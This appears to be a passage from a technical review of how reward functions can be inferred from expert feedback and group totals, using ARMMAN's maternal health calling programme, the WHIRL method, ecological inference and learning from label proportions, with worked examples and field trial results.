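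reward(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

Here λ measures how random the expert's choices are. Since *v* can be anything, the record leaves one number undetermined for each state. Counting gives the same answer for the mother, who has two states and two actions, and so four rewards to find. The record gives only the chance of a call in each state, which leaves two numbers undetermined, the constant and the shift from the first column of the table towards the second.

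If the expert never chooses at random, the record shows only which action is best, so far more rewards fit it. For example, any reward that is positive for the chosen action and zero for the others would fit.

### When does a second environment help?

The two rewards in the table give a call different values in a region where it raises the chance of listening from 0.4 to only 0.6. There, a call is worth 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198 under the first reward and still 0.297 under the second, so how often an expert calls would reveal which reward she has, if her goals are the same in both regions. Changing the discount to 0.5 would also distinguish the rewards, because a call in the original region would then be worth 0.15 under the first and 0.297 under the second.

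Cao and colleagues prove that two environments determine the reward up to a constant if they are *value-distinguishing*, which roughly means that no shaping except a constant fits both. A region where a call raises the chance from 0.5 to 0.8 fails this test, because the effect of a call is again 0.3 and a call is worth 0.297 under both rewards. They also warn that the inferred reward is unstable when the environments barely pass the test. If the effects in the two regions were 0.30 and 0.29, the value of a call in the second region would differ by only 0.01 between the two rewards, and ordinary estimation errors could hide that difference.

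WHIRL avoids part of the problem because its rewards depend only on a mother's state, which rules out rewards for the calls themselves. For a mother with two states, shaping can then add only a constant, provided that a call changes her chance of listening. The eight-state version, which tracks three weeks of listening, leaves more undetermined. A reward of 1 for listening in the latest week leads to the same calls as a reward of about 1.01 for listening in the week before, since the same value arrives a week later. By the shaping formula, four of a mother's eight rewards remain free, counting the constant, even if the record is complete.

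Later work extends these results without removing the ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers continuous states and actions, and adds that rewards can also vary freely in situations the expert never reaches. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that the ambiguity comes from the model, not from any particular estimator, so a better algorithm can't remove it.

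Several papers therefore choose one reward from the set by convention. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) adds a normalisation, *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) picks a least-squares solution, and *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) favours rewards with a simple structure. These conventions make the answer unique but don't guarantee that it is the true reward. Rawat and Rust's survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes a normalisation from economics that fixes the reward for one action in every state. Fixing the reward for "no call" at zero would select the second column of the table and imply that listening has no value.

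### What a fixed budget hides

A limit on the number of calls adds another kind of ambiguity. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) gives an example with two actions, where a rule allows the second action at most 75% of the time. The expert's reward is 0 for the first action and 2 for the second. Without the rule, she would choose the second action 88% of the time, so with the rule she chooses it 75% of the time. Any reward advantage of about 1.1 or more for the second action would also lead to 75%, so the record sets only a minimum for the advantage.

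ARMMAN's planner uses all 71 calls every week, so its record has the same defect. Adding 0.1 or 10 to the reward for every call raises all the indices equally and doesn't change who gets called. We can infer from the record which mothers have priority, but not whether a 72nd call would be worth the cost of another caller.

### How much does a group total determine?

Unlike a complete record, a directive doesn't contain a decision for each mother. For mothers with two states, only the difference between the two rewards matters, so the planner needs 2,127 differences. Suppose the manager were more precise than a directive and asked for exactly 50 of the 71 weekly calls to go to high-risk mothers. This gives one equation, because the other 21 calls must then go to low-risk mothers. More than 10^120 different lists of 71 mothers satisfy it. If a call helps every mother at least a little, each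 of those lists is the one the planner would choose under some set of rewards.

Finer groups would narrow down the reward but not determine it. If a manager could state an exact number of calls for each of the 245 combinations of age, income and education in ARMMAN's data, those numbers would give 244 independent equations for a given week and still leave almost 1,900 differences undetermined. Later weeks add information only to the extent that different mothers are listening.

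A choice between two outcome profiles gives an inequality, which narrows down the reward less than an equation would. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat a preference between two policies as a constraint that one policy's expected total reward is at least as high as the other's. Each answer therefore rules out only the rewards on one side of a boundary. Asking for such choices worked for heart transplants because Zilberstein and colleagues had only six weights to find, which add up to 1, but it would not be a practical way to find 2,127 separate differences.

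### What fills the gap in WHIRL

WHIRL still returns a definite reward for every mother. Most of the information missing from the directive comes from the random reassignment of calls within the target category, and some comes from the calls that high-risk mothers already received under the old policy.

The search determines whatever the feedback leaves open. It starts with every reward at zero, and any reward that doesn't affect the fit stays there. Starting from the old rewards of 1 and 0 would be just as defensible and would tend to keep the result closer to the old priorities.

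The learned rewards also depend on the optimiser and when it stops. Jain and colleagues use Adam, a standard optimiser that adjusts each step so that all the rewards move at similar speeds, with a step size of 0.01 and 30 rounds. If they used the same settings for ARMMAN's data, a reward could move about 0.3 from zero, and the difference between a mother's two rewards could reach about 0.6. This could be too little for a mother who responds weakly to calls, such as the one who needed a difference six times as large as another mother's. She can reach the required 0.6 if the other mother's difference settles at 0.1, but if it settles at 0.2, she needs 1.2. The search would then stop when she is halfway there, and she would get fewer calls because of a software setting.

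None of these choices is unreasonable, but the manager didn't make any of them. Running WHIRL with several random reassignments, starting points and stopping times would show which mothers' priorities depend on them. A mother's place on the list is due to the directive or the data if she is near the top in every run, and to the software if she moves between the top and the bottom.

### The same bonus at a different budget

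In the two-group example with eight mothers, a bonus of 0.06 for each call to group B and a bonus of 0.24 both give B two of the four calls, to the same two mothers. A manager who reviews the results can't tell the two bonuses apart, but the choice between them can matter later if the budget changes. The table shows how many calls B would get at other budgets.

| Total calls | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
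|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to B with a bonus of 0.06 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Calls to B with a bonus of 0.24 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

If one caller leaves and the programme can make only three calls, B gets one call under the smaller bonus and two under the larger. The manager approved neither result, and she may not have a view until someone asks her, because B can't get exactly half of three calls in a single week.

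New estimates can have the same effect at the old budget. Suppose better data show that a call raises the chance that B's second mother listens by 0.20 instead of 0.25. With the bonus of 0.06, she now ranks below A's third mother and B drops to one call, but with the bonus of 0.24 she keeps her call.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this problem is general. Under some technical conditions, a learned reward is guaranteed to give the right policy for slightly different transition probabilities and any constraint limits only if the feedback determined the reward up to a constant. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a stronger negative result for rewards that may depend on the next state as well as the current one. Wherever the transition probabilities change, the old data can leave the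 new expected reward completely unconstrained. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that changing the discount is also risky for a broad class of data sources.

The software should store the manager's request along with the reward, because a bonus that once gave the right result may no longer do so when the budget or the estimates change. If she asked for half of the calls to go to group B, the software can then calculate a new bonus that meets her request.

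### Does her listening matter more, or does a call help her more?

Because the simplest Whittle index multiplies the effect of a call by the difference in reward, a large effect and a large difference can stand in for each other:

| | Effect of a call | Difference in reward | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation | 0.30 | 1 | 0.297 |
| Second explanation | 0.15 | 2 | 0.297 |

WHIRL takes the effects as given and fits the reward differences to them, so any error in the effects appears in the learned rewards as a preference. If the true effect is 0.15 but the software uses 0.30, WHIRL infers a difference of 1 where it should be 2. The calls are still right because the two errors cancel. But if ARMMAN later corrects the effect and keeps the learned rewards, the mother's index falls to 0.149 and she may lose her place, although neither her situation nor the manager's wishes have changed.

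A directive can also be about the effects of calls. One directive that Jain and colleagues tested moved calls to mothers who respond strongly to them. The index already accounts for how strongly each mother responds, so WHIRL can follow the directive only by giving these mothers a larger reward for listening, as if their health mattered more. The learned reward would stay larger for them even if new data showed that they no longer respond.

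The directive about risk may have the same ambiguity. The staff think listening matters less for low-risk mothers, and Jain and colleagues also write that the "lift" from ARMMAN's intervention is very low for these mothers. This could mean that listening improves their health less, which belongs in the reward, or that calls don't get them to listen, in which case the right response is to check the transition probabilities. The manager's request is the same in both cases, so the software can't distinguish them. Asking her why she wants the change would help, and so would estimating the effects from calls assigned at random.

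### What narrows the set of rewards?

Asking about another budget takes little effort. In the two-group example, a manager who wants B to have two of four calls has narrowed the bonus to between 0.05 and 0.25. Suppose we then ask her to imagine having only three calls. The bonus must be below 0.15 if she gives B one of them, and above 0.15 if she gives B two. No other budget would narrow the range further, because within it the ranking of the eight mothers changes only at 0.15. After this question, all the remaining bonuses lead to the same calls at every budget.

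The question about three calls is useful because the candidate rewards disagree about the answer. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) build a method on this idea in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. They prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can fail to rule out rewards that fail in another. Their algorithm first picks environments that rule out different rewards, then the most informative feedback within each. In simulated grid worlds, the learned rewards led to optimal behaviour in environments the algorithm had never used. Rewards learned from the same amount of feedback spread at random did substantially worse. The algorithm needed only about 4 to 12 environments on average, depending on the task and feedback type.

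However, the simulated teacher in these tests knows the true reward and uses it to choose the feedback. A health programme has no such teacher, so its software would have to generate several rewards that fit the manager's answers so far, simulate them under different budgets and transition probabilities, and show her a case where their group results differ.

The software can also keep the whole set of plausible rewards instead of picking one. According to Lazzati and Metelli, most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from this set and then act as if it were the true one. They propose choosing the action whose worst possible loss is smallest. With three calls and a bonus anywhere from 0.05 to 0.25, giving B either one call or two loses up to 0.10 compared with the best choice. Alternating between them loses at most 0.05 on average. With four calls the worst loss is zero, because every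 bonus in the range leads to the same calls. The manager's answer is therefore enough for four calls but not for three, and the programme can use the size of the worst loss to decide when to ask again.

If some rewards are more likely than others, a probability distribution is more informative than a worst case. For example, if every bonus from 0.05 to 0.25 is equally likely, there is a 50% chance that B should get one of the three calls and a 50% chance that it should get two, which a single value for the bonus would not show.

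In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) estimate such a distribution jointly from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and signals to stop. For each type, they specify how likely a piece of feedback would be under a given reward, and a neural network learns a mean and a variance for the reward in each situation. The likelihoods determine how much each type counts, so nobody has to set weights by hand.

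Baur and colleagues tested the method in three grid worlds, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is about the best possible. The method scored 100, 100 and 95 with all four types of feedback together, while its best scores with demonstrations, comparisons or ratings alone were 80, 95 and 78. Part of this advantage comes from having more feedback. When they fixed the total amount, a single informative type often did better than a mixture in the grid worlds, although mixtures matched or beat the best single type in the other tasks.

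Combining feedback types also protected against errors in most types, but not against errors in the demonstrations. In two of the grid worlds, misjudging how reliable the demonstrations were cut the combined method's score to between 38 and 50. Adding other feedback to WHIRL could carry the same risk, because its edited records serve as demonstrations. All the feedback in these tests was simulated and concerned individual runs, so the benefit for judgements about groups remains a conjecture.

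Skalse and colleagues explain that combining two data sources narrows the set of possible rewards more than either does alone if each rules out rewards that the other allows. But most of the sources they study have similar ambiguities within a single environment, so they recommend data from several environments. For a calling programme, asking about a second budget may therefore help more than asking a second kind of question about the first.

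Another option is to allow fewer rewards from the start. If every mother's reward difference has to be a base amount plus a fixed amount for each point of her risk score, we only need to find two numbers. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a test for whether a restriction like this makes the reward identifiable, and a computer can run it in advance. However, the formula may be wrong, and a manager who cares about something other than risk can no longer express it.

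### Is a unique reward necessary?

Skalse and colleagues point out that identifying a unique reward is often unnecessary. If every reward that fits the feedback leads to the same result in the intended use, it doesn't matter which one the software picks. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) has a similar aim for situations with several decision-makers, seeking a reward that approximately preserves their behaviour rather than the exact reward.

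The tests of MAVRL support this view. Baur and colleagues also measured how far each learned reward was from the true one, using a distance that runs from 0 to 1 and ignores constants, scale and shaping. In the three grid worlds where the combined method behaved nearly perfectly, scoring between 95 and 100, its learned rewards were still far from the true ones, at distances between 0.38 and 0.52.

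For ARMMAN, this is a good reason to use a learned reward over the next few weeks, with the same mothers, budget and estimates as in the what-if simulation. But the manager has checked only what the simulation showed. Group totals alone wouldn't have shown that the hand-made rewards left out most high-risk mothers. If she cares about how calls are spread within each group, the simulation has to show that too.

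The argument also stops applying when the budget changes, when someone re-estimates the effects of calls, or when new mothers join. New mothers are the most frequent problem, since women register all the time. WHIRL learns a separate pair of rewards for each mother in the old records, so it has none for a new mother. Someone has to derive her rewards from those of similar mothers, and the manager's feedback doesn't determine which mothers count as similar.

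## Can individual-level values be recovered from group totals?

To set a new mother's rewards, a programme would have to rely on what it knows about groups of mothers. Statisticians have long worked on a similar problem, where they know each group's average result and want the average for each type of person in it. They can solve it under certain conditions, which also apply to a manager's judgements about groups.

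### Two equations with two unknowns

In an invented example, two clinics know how many of their mothers own a phone and how many listened last week, but not which mothers listened. At the first clinic, 80% own a phone and 62% listened. At the second, 20% own a phone and 38% listened. If *a* is the share of phone owners who listen and *b* is the share of other mothers who do, then

0.8a + 0.2b = 0.62

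0.2a + 0.8b = 0.38

Adding the equations gives a + b = 1, and subtracting them gives a − b = 0.4. So 70% of owners and 30% of the others listen.

This works only because the clinics have different mixes. If half of the mothers at each clinic owned a phone, both averages would be 50% and both equations would reduce to a + b = 1. The values 0.7 and 0.3 would fit, but so would 0.5 and 0.5. Adding a hundred more clinics with the same mix would only give the same equation again.

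When groups have nearly the same mix of people, small errors in the averages can change the estimate a lot. With 55% owners at one clinic and 45% at the other, the averages would be 52% and 48%. Recording the 52% as 53% would raise the estimated gap between owners and others from 40 points to 50, while the same error at the original clinics would raise it only to about 42. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026) note in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* that estimates of how differently men and women vote are unstable because nearly every district has about as many men as women.

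### The ecological fallacy

The calculation also assumes that phone owners listen equally often at both clinics. Suppose instead that the first clinic is in a town with better reception, where everyone listens more:

| | Owners who listen | Others who listen | All mothers who listen |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clinic (80% owners) | 60% | 70% | 62% |
| Second clinic (20% owners) | 30% | 40% | 38% |

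The totals are the same as before, but now phone owners listen less than other mothers at both clinics. Concluding from the totals that phone owners at a given clinic listen more would be an *ecological fallacy*, which is mistaking a relationship between groups for one between individuals.

Robinson, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), gave the classic example. In the 1930 US census, 9.9% of people born abroad were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of those born in the country, so foreign birth and illiteracy had a weak positive correlation of 0.118. Across states, the correlation was −0.526, because immigrants tended to settle where the native-born population was more literate. (A later correction to his state data changed this figure to −0.46.)

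Kuriwaki and McCartan describe a case where the fallacy would lead to an absurd conclusion. In the 1968 presidential election, the segregationist George Wallace did best in the North Carolina counties with the most Black residents. Yet in a survey of the former Confederate states, only 0.3% of Black voters said they had voted for him. His support came from white voters, and in North Carolina it was strongest among those in counties with many Black residents.

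Avoiding the fallacy requires that a type's average in a group be unrelated to the group's mix and size, at least among groups that are alike in other recorded ways. For the clinics, this would mean comparing places with equally good reception. But such controls can remove the variation the method needs. Kuriwaki and McCartan consider controlling for the share of each county's population that was enslaved in 1860. White voters in counties with a similar history may well have similar views, but those counties also have similar shares of Black residents today, so the estimates become unstable.

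McCartan and Kuriwaki (2025), in *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data*, prove that each type's average in the whole population can be recovered if this condition holds and the mixes vary enough. These conditions don't determine the averages within any single group.

Without the condition, the totals still set limits. At the first clinic, between 52.5% and 77.5% of owners must listen. If the clinics are equally large, the combined limits are 42% to 82% for owners and 18% to 58% for the others. These ranges overlap, so they don't show which type listens more. McCartan and Kuriwaki report that such ranges almost always overlap in practice. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) narrows them by assuming only the direction of certain relationships, such as whether people of either type listen more where owners are common.

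When Kuriwaki and McCartan tested several methods on election data with known answers, all of them tended to overestimate how differently racial groups vote and to underestimate how many people split their vote between parties. Evidently, even when the right condition is known, the methods can fail if the available records can't satisfy it.

### Learning from label proportions

In *learning from label proportions*, a model is trained to predict individual labels from data that includes every individual's features, such as age and education, but only the average label of each group, or *bag*. Advertisers face this problem when a privacy system reports how many purchases followed a batch of clicks, but not which clicks led to them.

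The simplest method is *proportion matching*, which trains a model so that its average prediction for each bag matches the known average. *On Learning from Label Proportions* (Yu, Choromanski and colleagues, 2014) shows when this gives correct individual predictions. The method does well if nearly everyone in a bag has the same label. Suppose 19 of 20 mothers listen, and the model predicts the right number of listeners but picks the wrong mother as the exception. It is still right about 18 of them. But if exactly half of every bag listens, a model can match every average and be wrong about every mother. The paper also proves guarantees for less uniform bags whose members are drawn independently from the same population.

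Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions*, calculated how much data the task requires. Their result is for yes-or-no labels, squared error and bags put together at random. Let *k* be the bag size and β the acceptable error beyond that of the best available model. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the number of people needed is

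k/β if the true model is among the candidates

k/β² if it isn't

They also prove that no method can improve on the first rate in general. Since each bag contains *k* people, the number of bags needed hardly depends on their size, and a bag's total is about as informative as one person's label. If 1,000 labelled people would be enough, bags of 30 would require about 30,000 people.

Differences between people mostly cancel out in a total. Suppose two models predict the same overall rate of listening but disagree about who listens. In a random bag of *k* people, their predicted totals typically differ by an amount proportional to the square root of *k*. Chance variation in the actual total also grows with the square root of *k*, so a bigger bag doesn't make it easier to tell which model is right. But if the models disagree about the overall rate, the differences add up, and large bags do little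 harm.

Earlier guarantees required much more data. For bags of size k, EasyLLP, a 2023 method, needed data in proportion to k², and a 2024 method needed data in proportion to k³. For bags of 30, these factors are 900 and 27,000, compared with 30 for the new method, although EasyLLP's guarantee covers more kinds of error. The new method reduces noise by checking whether bags with more predicted listeners than usual also have more actual listeners than usual. *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions* (Applebaum, Dick and colleagues, 2025) extended the linear rate to other measures of error and to more than two classes.

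### Bags that aren't random

Real groups, such as the mothers of one village, aren't random. *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows people with similar features to share a bag. It still assumes that, given everyone's features, the labels are independent of each other and of the bag. This assumption would fail at the two clinics unless reception were one of the features.

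Their method, LLP-MM, uses more of the information in each total. Suppose many bags each contain four mothers with the same four profiles, and on average two of the four listen. One model gives each mother a 50% chance of listening. Another gives two particular mothers a 100% chance and the other two a 0% chance. Both match the average, but the number of listeners should vary from bag to bag under the first model and always be two under the second. The share of pairs in which both mothers listen should average 1/4 under the first and 1/6 under the second. LLP-MM matches the averages, these pair shares, and similar shares for larger sets.

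Pair shares alone don't show which two mothers listen, so the software also needs bags with other combinations of profiles. Ma and colleagues prove that, if the true model is among the candidates, matching larger sets can only narrow the range of best-fitting models. They don't prove that the range narrows to the true model.

They tested the method on standard image collections. The table shows the share of individual images each method classified correctly in a ten-class collection.

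| Images per bag | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random bags, proportion matching | 93.5% | 90.1% | 75.2% | 60.0% |
| Random bags, LLP-MM | 94.0% | 92.0% | 84.1% | 66.7% |
| Bags of similar images, proportion matching | 93.3% | 91.3% | 86.3% | 72.9% |
| Bags of similar images, LLP-MM | 94.0% | 92.3% | 89.1% | 75.2% |

Accuracy falls as the bags grow because the same images make fewer bags. Grouping similar images helps when the bags are large, probably because the mix of classes then varies more from bag to bag. With 100 classes and bags of 128 randomly chosen images, LLP-MM's accuracy was only 24%.

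These figures are somewhat optimistic because they are the best accuracies reached on the test images during training, and someone with only group totals couldn't tell when to stop training.

Ma and colleagues also tried LLP-MM on blood cells of 13 types, grouped mostly by patient. Proportion matching scored 29% on a measure that counts rare and common types equally. LLP-MM scored 52% when it matched sets of up to three cells and 70% with sets of up to eight. But Ma and colleagues acknowledge that cells from one patient may share unrecorded influences, which would violate the independence assumption.

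### Inferring a reward from a summary

A planner's reward is harder to recover than a label, because a total then summarises a whole series of decisions. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data*, ask what we can learn about a commuter's taste in scenery if we know only how long her journeys take. In this version with invented numbers, she has three routes, and each candidate reward gives her a probability of choosing each one:

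| Route | Minutes | Likes parks and rivers | Likes parks and factories | Likes short journeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Factory | 20 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Park | 30 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

A 20-minute journey could follow the river or pass the factory, so its probability is the sum of those two routes' probabilities, which is 0.4 under each of the first two rewards and 0.9 under the third. If four of five journeys took 30 minutes and the other took 20, the likelihood is 0.6⁴ × 0.4, or about 0.052, under each of the first two rewards and only 0.00009 under the third. These durations nearly rule out a taste for short journeys, but more durations could not show whether she prefers rivers or factories, because those two rewards give each duration the same probability.

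The general formula works the same way. For a reward with parameters θ,

likelihood(θ) = Π over summaries [ Σ over paths P(summary | path) × P(path | θ) ]

A path is a full sequence of states and actions, and its probability depends on the best policy under θ. The method requires a known rule for turning paths into summaries.

The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so Kangasrääsiö and Kaski propose two approximations. The first simulates perhaps 1,000 paths under a candidate reward and averages the probability that each would produce the observed summary. This can fail if none of the paths fits. The second, *approximate Bayesian computation*, simulates summaries and measures how close they are to the observed ones, so it doesn't need an exact match. Both methods use a statistical model of the results so far to choose which reward to try next.

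In one experiment, a simulated agent crossed a grid with two or three kinds of terrain, and the software received only the agent's starting point and number of steps. Both approximations recovered each terrain's penalty about as accurately as the exact formula on grids small enough for the comparison.

In another experiment, real people searched for an item in a computer menu. From the time each search took and whether the item was there, the software estimated how long people's eyes rested on each point, how long they took to select an item and how often they remembered the menu. The fitted model predicted an average of 980 milliseconds when the item was present, close to the actual 970. But it predicted 3.1 eye movements per search, while people made 2.2. Because the fit used only the times, it could match them while getting people's behaviour during the search wrong.

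Each summary in this method covers one path, so it adds up decisions over time rather than across people. A calling programme could treat all its mothers as one system and use the weekly calls to each group as the summary. But the experiments had at most three unknowns, and WHIRL has 4,254. The method would be realistic only if the rewards came from a short formula, such as the one based on a mother's risk score.

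### Imitating players from their end-of-level totals

Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble (2023), in *Adversarial Imitation Learning On Aggregated Data*, trained a video-game agent, AILAD, to play like people without seeing their moves. They had 25 people play ten levels each and kept seven totals per level, such as shots fired and healing used. They used eight of the levels for training. A neural network learned to distinguish the players' totals from the agent's, and the agent earned a reward when its totals looked like a player's. The agent also received random numbers before each level, which let it vary its style.

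AILAD therefore tries to match the whole distribution of totals, including which ones occur together, and not only their averages. Its reward for a level is

reward = f(totals) − log(how often the agent already produces these totals)

where *f* is the part that the network learns. As in visitation matching, the reward falls for results that the agent produces too often. The reward therefore keeps changing during training, and the agent gets it only at the end of a level.

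The table compares AILAD with the players and with CARMI, an earlier method that penalises the agent for its distance from target totals. The agents trained on the first two rows but not on the last two.

| | Players | AILAD | CARMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shots | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Stabs | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Health lost by own team | 31% | 55% | 72% |
| Levels won | 89% | 66% | 20% |

The AILAD agent shot and stabbed nearly as often as the players but won far fewer levels. On a new level, it won 56% of the time, while the players won 91%. The difference must lie in details that the seven totals leave out. Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues say they can guarantee little about whether the agent's overall behaviour matches the experts'. A calling programme that matched only each group's share of calls could likewise call the wrong mothers within each group, or call in the wrong weeks.

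### Where the analogy with expert feedback holds

A manager could answer questions that have the same form as the clinic example. Suppose she gives a week of listening by every mother an average value of 0.62 at the first clinic and 0.38 at the second. The same two equations give values of 0.7 for a phone owner's listening and 0.3 for another mother's. As before, the clinics need different mixes of mothers, and she must value mothers of the same type equally at both. If she gives the second clinic extra weight because it is far from a hospital, the calculation will wrongly attribute that weight mostly to mothers without phones.

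A directive could also be treated as summary data. Suppose a directive moves one call to a group of two high-risk mothers, and the manager doesn't say which one should get it. Because WHIRL edits the record at random, it looks for rewards that make the two equally likely to get the call. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski's formula would instead add the probabilities of the two possible records. A 50–50 split and a 90–10 split would then fit equally well, so the split would remain uncertain and the method wouldn't infer that the manager prefers an even one.

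### Where it fails

Unlike a total, which measures what happened, a directive describes a desired change. "More calls to high-risk mothers" contains no number to put on the right-hand side of an equation, and its meaning depends on how many calls they get now. A target share supplies a number, but it may be impossible to reach, like the target of 90% of engaged weeks in VORTEX's simulation. An impossible total has zero likelihood under every reward, so the summary-data formula can't choose between rewards. A correctly measured total can't have this problem, because some behaviour produced it.

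Totals of calls or listening also measure behaviour, not its value. A programme that learned from them that 70% of phone owners listen could improve its transition probabilities, but it wouldn't learn how much their listening matters.

The results on label proportions rely on hundreds or thousands of bags, while a manager may make one remark about one population. If a bag carries about as much information as one label, an exact total for all 597 high-risk mothers in Mumbai would carry about as much as one mother's label. Those results also assume that one person's label doesn't affect another's, but with only 71 calls a week, calling one mother means not calling someone else.

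Finally, there may be no individual values for an algorithm to recover. A manager who asks for more calls to high-risk mothers may never have considered how two of them compare. If someone asks her to compare them, she may form her view only then, and it may depend on what the question tells her about the two women. Labels, by contrast, exist even if the software isn't given them. Robinson could check the correlation between states against the census count of individuals, and Ma and colleagues could check their predictions against the true classes of the images.

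## What do these methods assume, and what has been tested?

Even if a reward perfectly expresses a manager's wishes, calls can go to the wrong mothers, because the planner also relies on estimates of how mothers respond to calls, and the manager relies on categories and statistics that may mislead her. ARMMAN's field trials tested parts of this system, but with a fixed reward of 1 for listening and 0 for not listening, rather than one learned from expert feedback.

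### The right reward with the wrong effect

In an invented example, a manager thinks a week of listening is worth 2 for a high-risk mother and 1 for a low-risk mother, and the planner uses exactly these rewards. A call raises the share of high-risk mothers who listen the following week from 40% to 60%. The records contain only 40 calls to high-risk mothers, and by chance 20 of these calls were followed by a week of listening, instead of the expected 24. The estimated effect of a call is therefore 10 percentage points instead of 20.

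| | True effect | Estimated effect | Reward for listening | True index | Estimated index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk mothers | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.396 | 0.198 |
| Low-risk mothers | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.297 | 0.297 |

The planner calls low-risk mothers first, and each call yields 0.3 points the following week instead of 0.4. With 40 recorded calls, chance alone would reverse the order about one time in five, even if the estimate for low-risk mothers were exact.

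A what-if simulation with the same estimates would support the mistake, because it would predict only 0.2 points from each call to a high-risk mother. The manager might still notice that these mothers get few calls and object, and WHIRL would then compensate by raising their reward. Weights chosen by comparing outcome profiles wouldn't adjust this way.

### Why are the effects of calls hard to estimate?

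ARMMAN can call only about 2% of its mothers each week (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *Context in Public Health for Underserved Communities*), so at any given time many or most have never had a call. Grouping mothers helps only to a limited extent, because each group still gets few calls. Mate and colleagues used 40 clusters with two states each, or 80 combinations, and their field trial had about 1,575 planned calls in seven weeks. If health workers had spread these calls evenly, each combination would have had about 20, and the estimated chance of listening after a call would have had a standard error of about 0.11, more than half the true effect in the example.

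Real calls aren't spread evenly, either. In the first week of the trial, the planner chose mothers from just four clusters, and none of them had listened the week before. If the planner underestimates the effect of calls on one cluster, it stops calling those mothers and never collects the data that would correct the estimate. Making a few calls at random each week would prevent this, but would make that week's results slightly worse.

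Mate and colleagues grouped mothers into clusters by their behaviour in weeks without calls, for which they had plenty of data. They then trained a model to predict a new mother's cluster from her registration details. The approach assumes that mothers who behave alike without calls also respond alike to calls. A few clusters lacked data on calls, so the researchers filled in the missing values with a rule of thumb. The tests of the Social Choice Language Model used artificial values for all the effects of calls.

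Liang and colleagues use a statistical model to estimate how each mother responds to calls, and they update the estimates every week. The model can learn from how she behaves when she isn't called and from mothers with similar characteristics. In a simulation with 500 mothers and ten calls a week, it did 61% better than the next-best method. But the simulator generated each mother's behaviour from her recorded characteristics, which favoured a model that uses them over methods that learn about each mother separately. In another simulation, the researchers made each mother's behaviour uninformative about the others'. With 400 mothers and ten calls a week, none of the methods then did significantly better over 50 weeks than calling mothers at random.

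### Planning with a range of effects

A planner can also allow for errors in the estimates. In *Robust Planning over Restless Groups*, Killian, Biswas and colleagues (2023) resample the records many times to find a plausible range for each group's transition probabilities. They then look for the policy with the smallest worst-case *regret*, which is the reward lost compared with the best policy for the true probabilities. To do this, they find the probabilities within the ranges that give the current policy the most regret, add a policy that does well under those probabilities, and repeat both steps several times. The result is a random mix of policies.

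In the example, suppose the effect on high-risk mothers could be anything from 0 to 0.20. The loss could reach 0.1 points per call if every call goes to low-risk mothers, and 0.3 if every call goes to high-risk mothers. Giving a quarter of the calls to high-risk mothers limits the loss to 0.075 and provides new data about them.

Killian and colleagues simulated 15,320 mothers in 40 groups with 100 calls a week. Their method's worst-case regret was nearly half that of a planner that used the middle of each range. They looked for the worst case only among the probabilities the imaginary opponent had picked during the search, so a worse case may exist. The ranges also cover only chance variation. If health workers had tended to call mothers who were about to start listening anyway, the effect of calls would look too large in every resampled version of the records.

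### The first field trial

Mate and colleagues tested ARMMAN's planner on 23,003 mothers, starting on 26 April 2021, and published the results in 2022. They randomly split them into three groups of about 7,668. All the mothers received the automated messages and could request a call. The first group got no other calls. In the second, health workers called mothers in order of enrolment, as nonprofits often do. In the third, health workers called the mothers with the highest Whittle index. The second and third groups each got an average of 225 calls a week for seven weeks, enough to reach about 20% of each group. The callers didn't know which group a mother was in.

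Listening usually declines over time, so each week the researchers counted how many fewer mothers were listening than at the start, then added up these losses over the trial.

| Group | Weeks of listening lost | Reduction compared with no extra calls | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra calls | 1,944 | – | – |
| Calls in order of enrolment | 1,843 | 5.2% | 0.740 |
| Calls by Whittle index | 1,322 | 32.0% | 0.044 |

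Each planned call saved about 0.4 weeks of listening. The planner's group lost 28.3% fewer weeks than the group called by rota, in order of enrolment, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.098). The trial is therefore better evidence that planned calls work than that they beat a simple rota. Other evidence suggests that a rota is weak, since *Limited Resource Allocation in a Non-Markovian World* (2023) found in tests on ARMMAN's data that calling mothers in turn did about as well as calling them at random.

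The trial supports using the Whittle index and the clusters to increase listening. It didn't test whether a learned reward captures what managers want, because every mother had the same reward and no manager gave a directive.

### Better estimates, same reward

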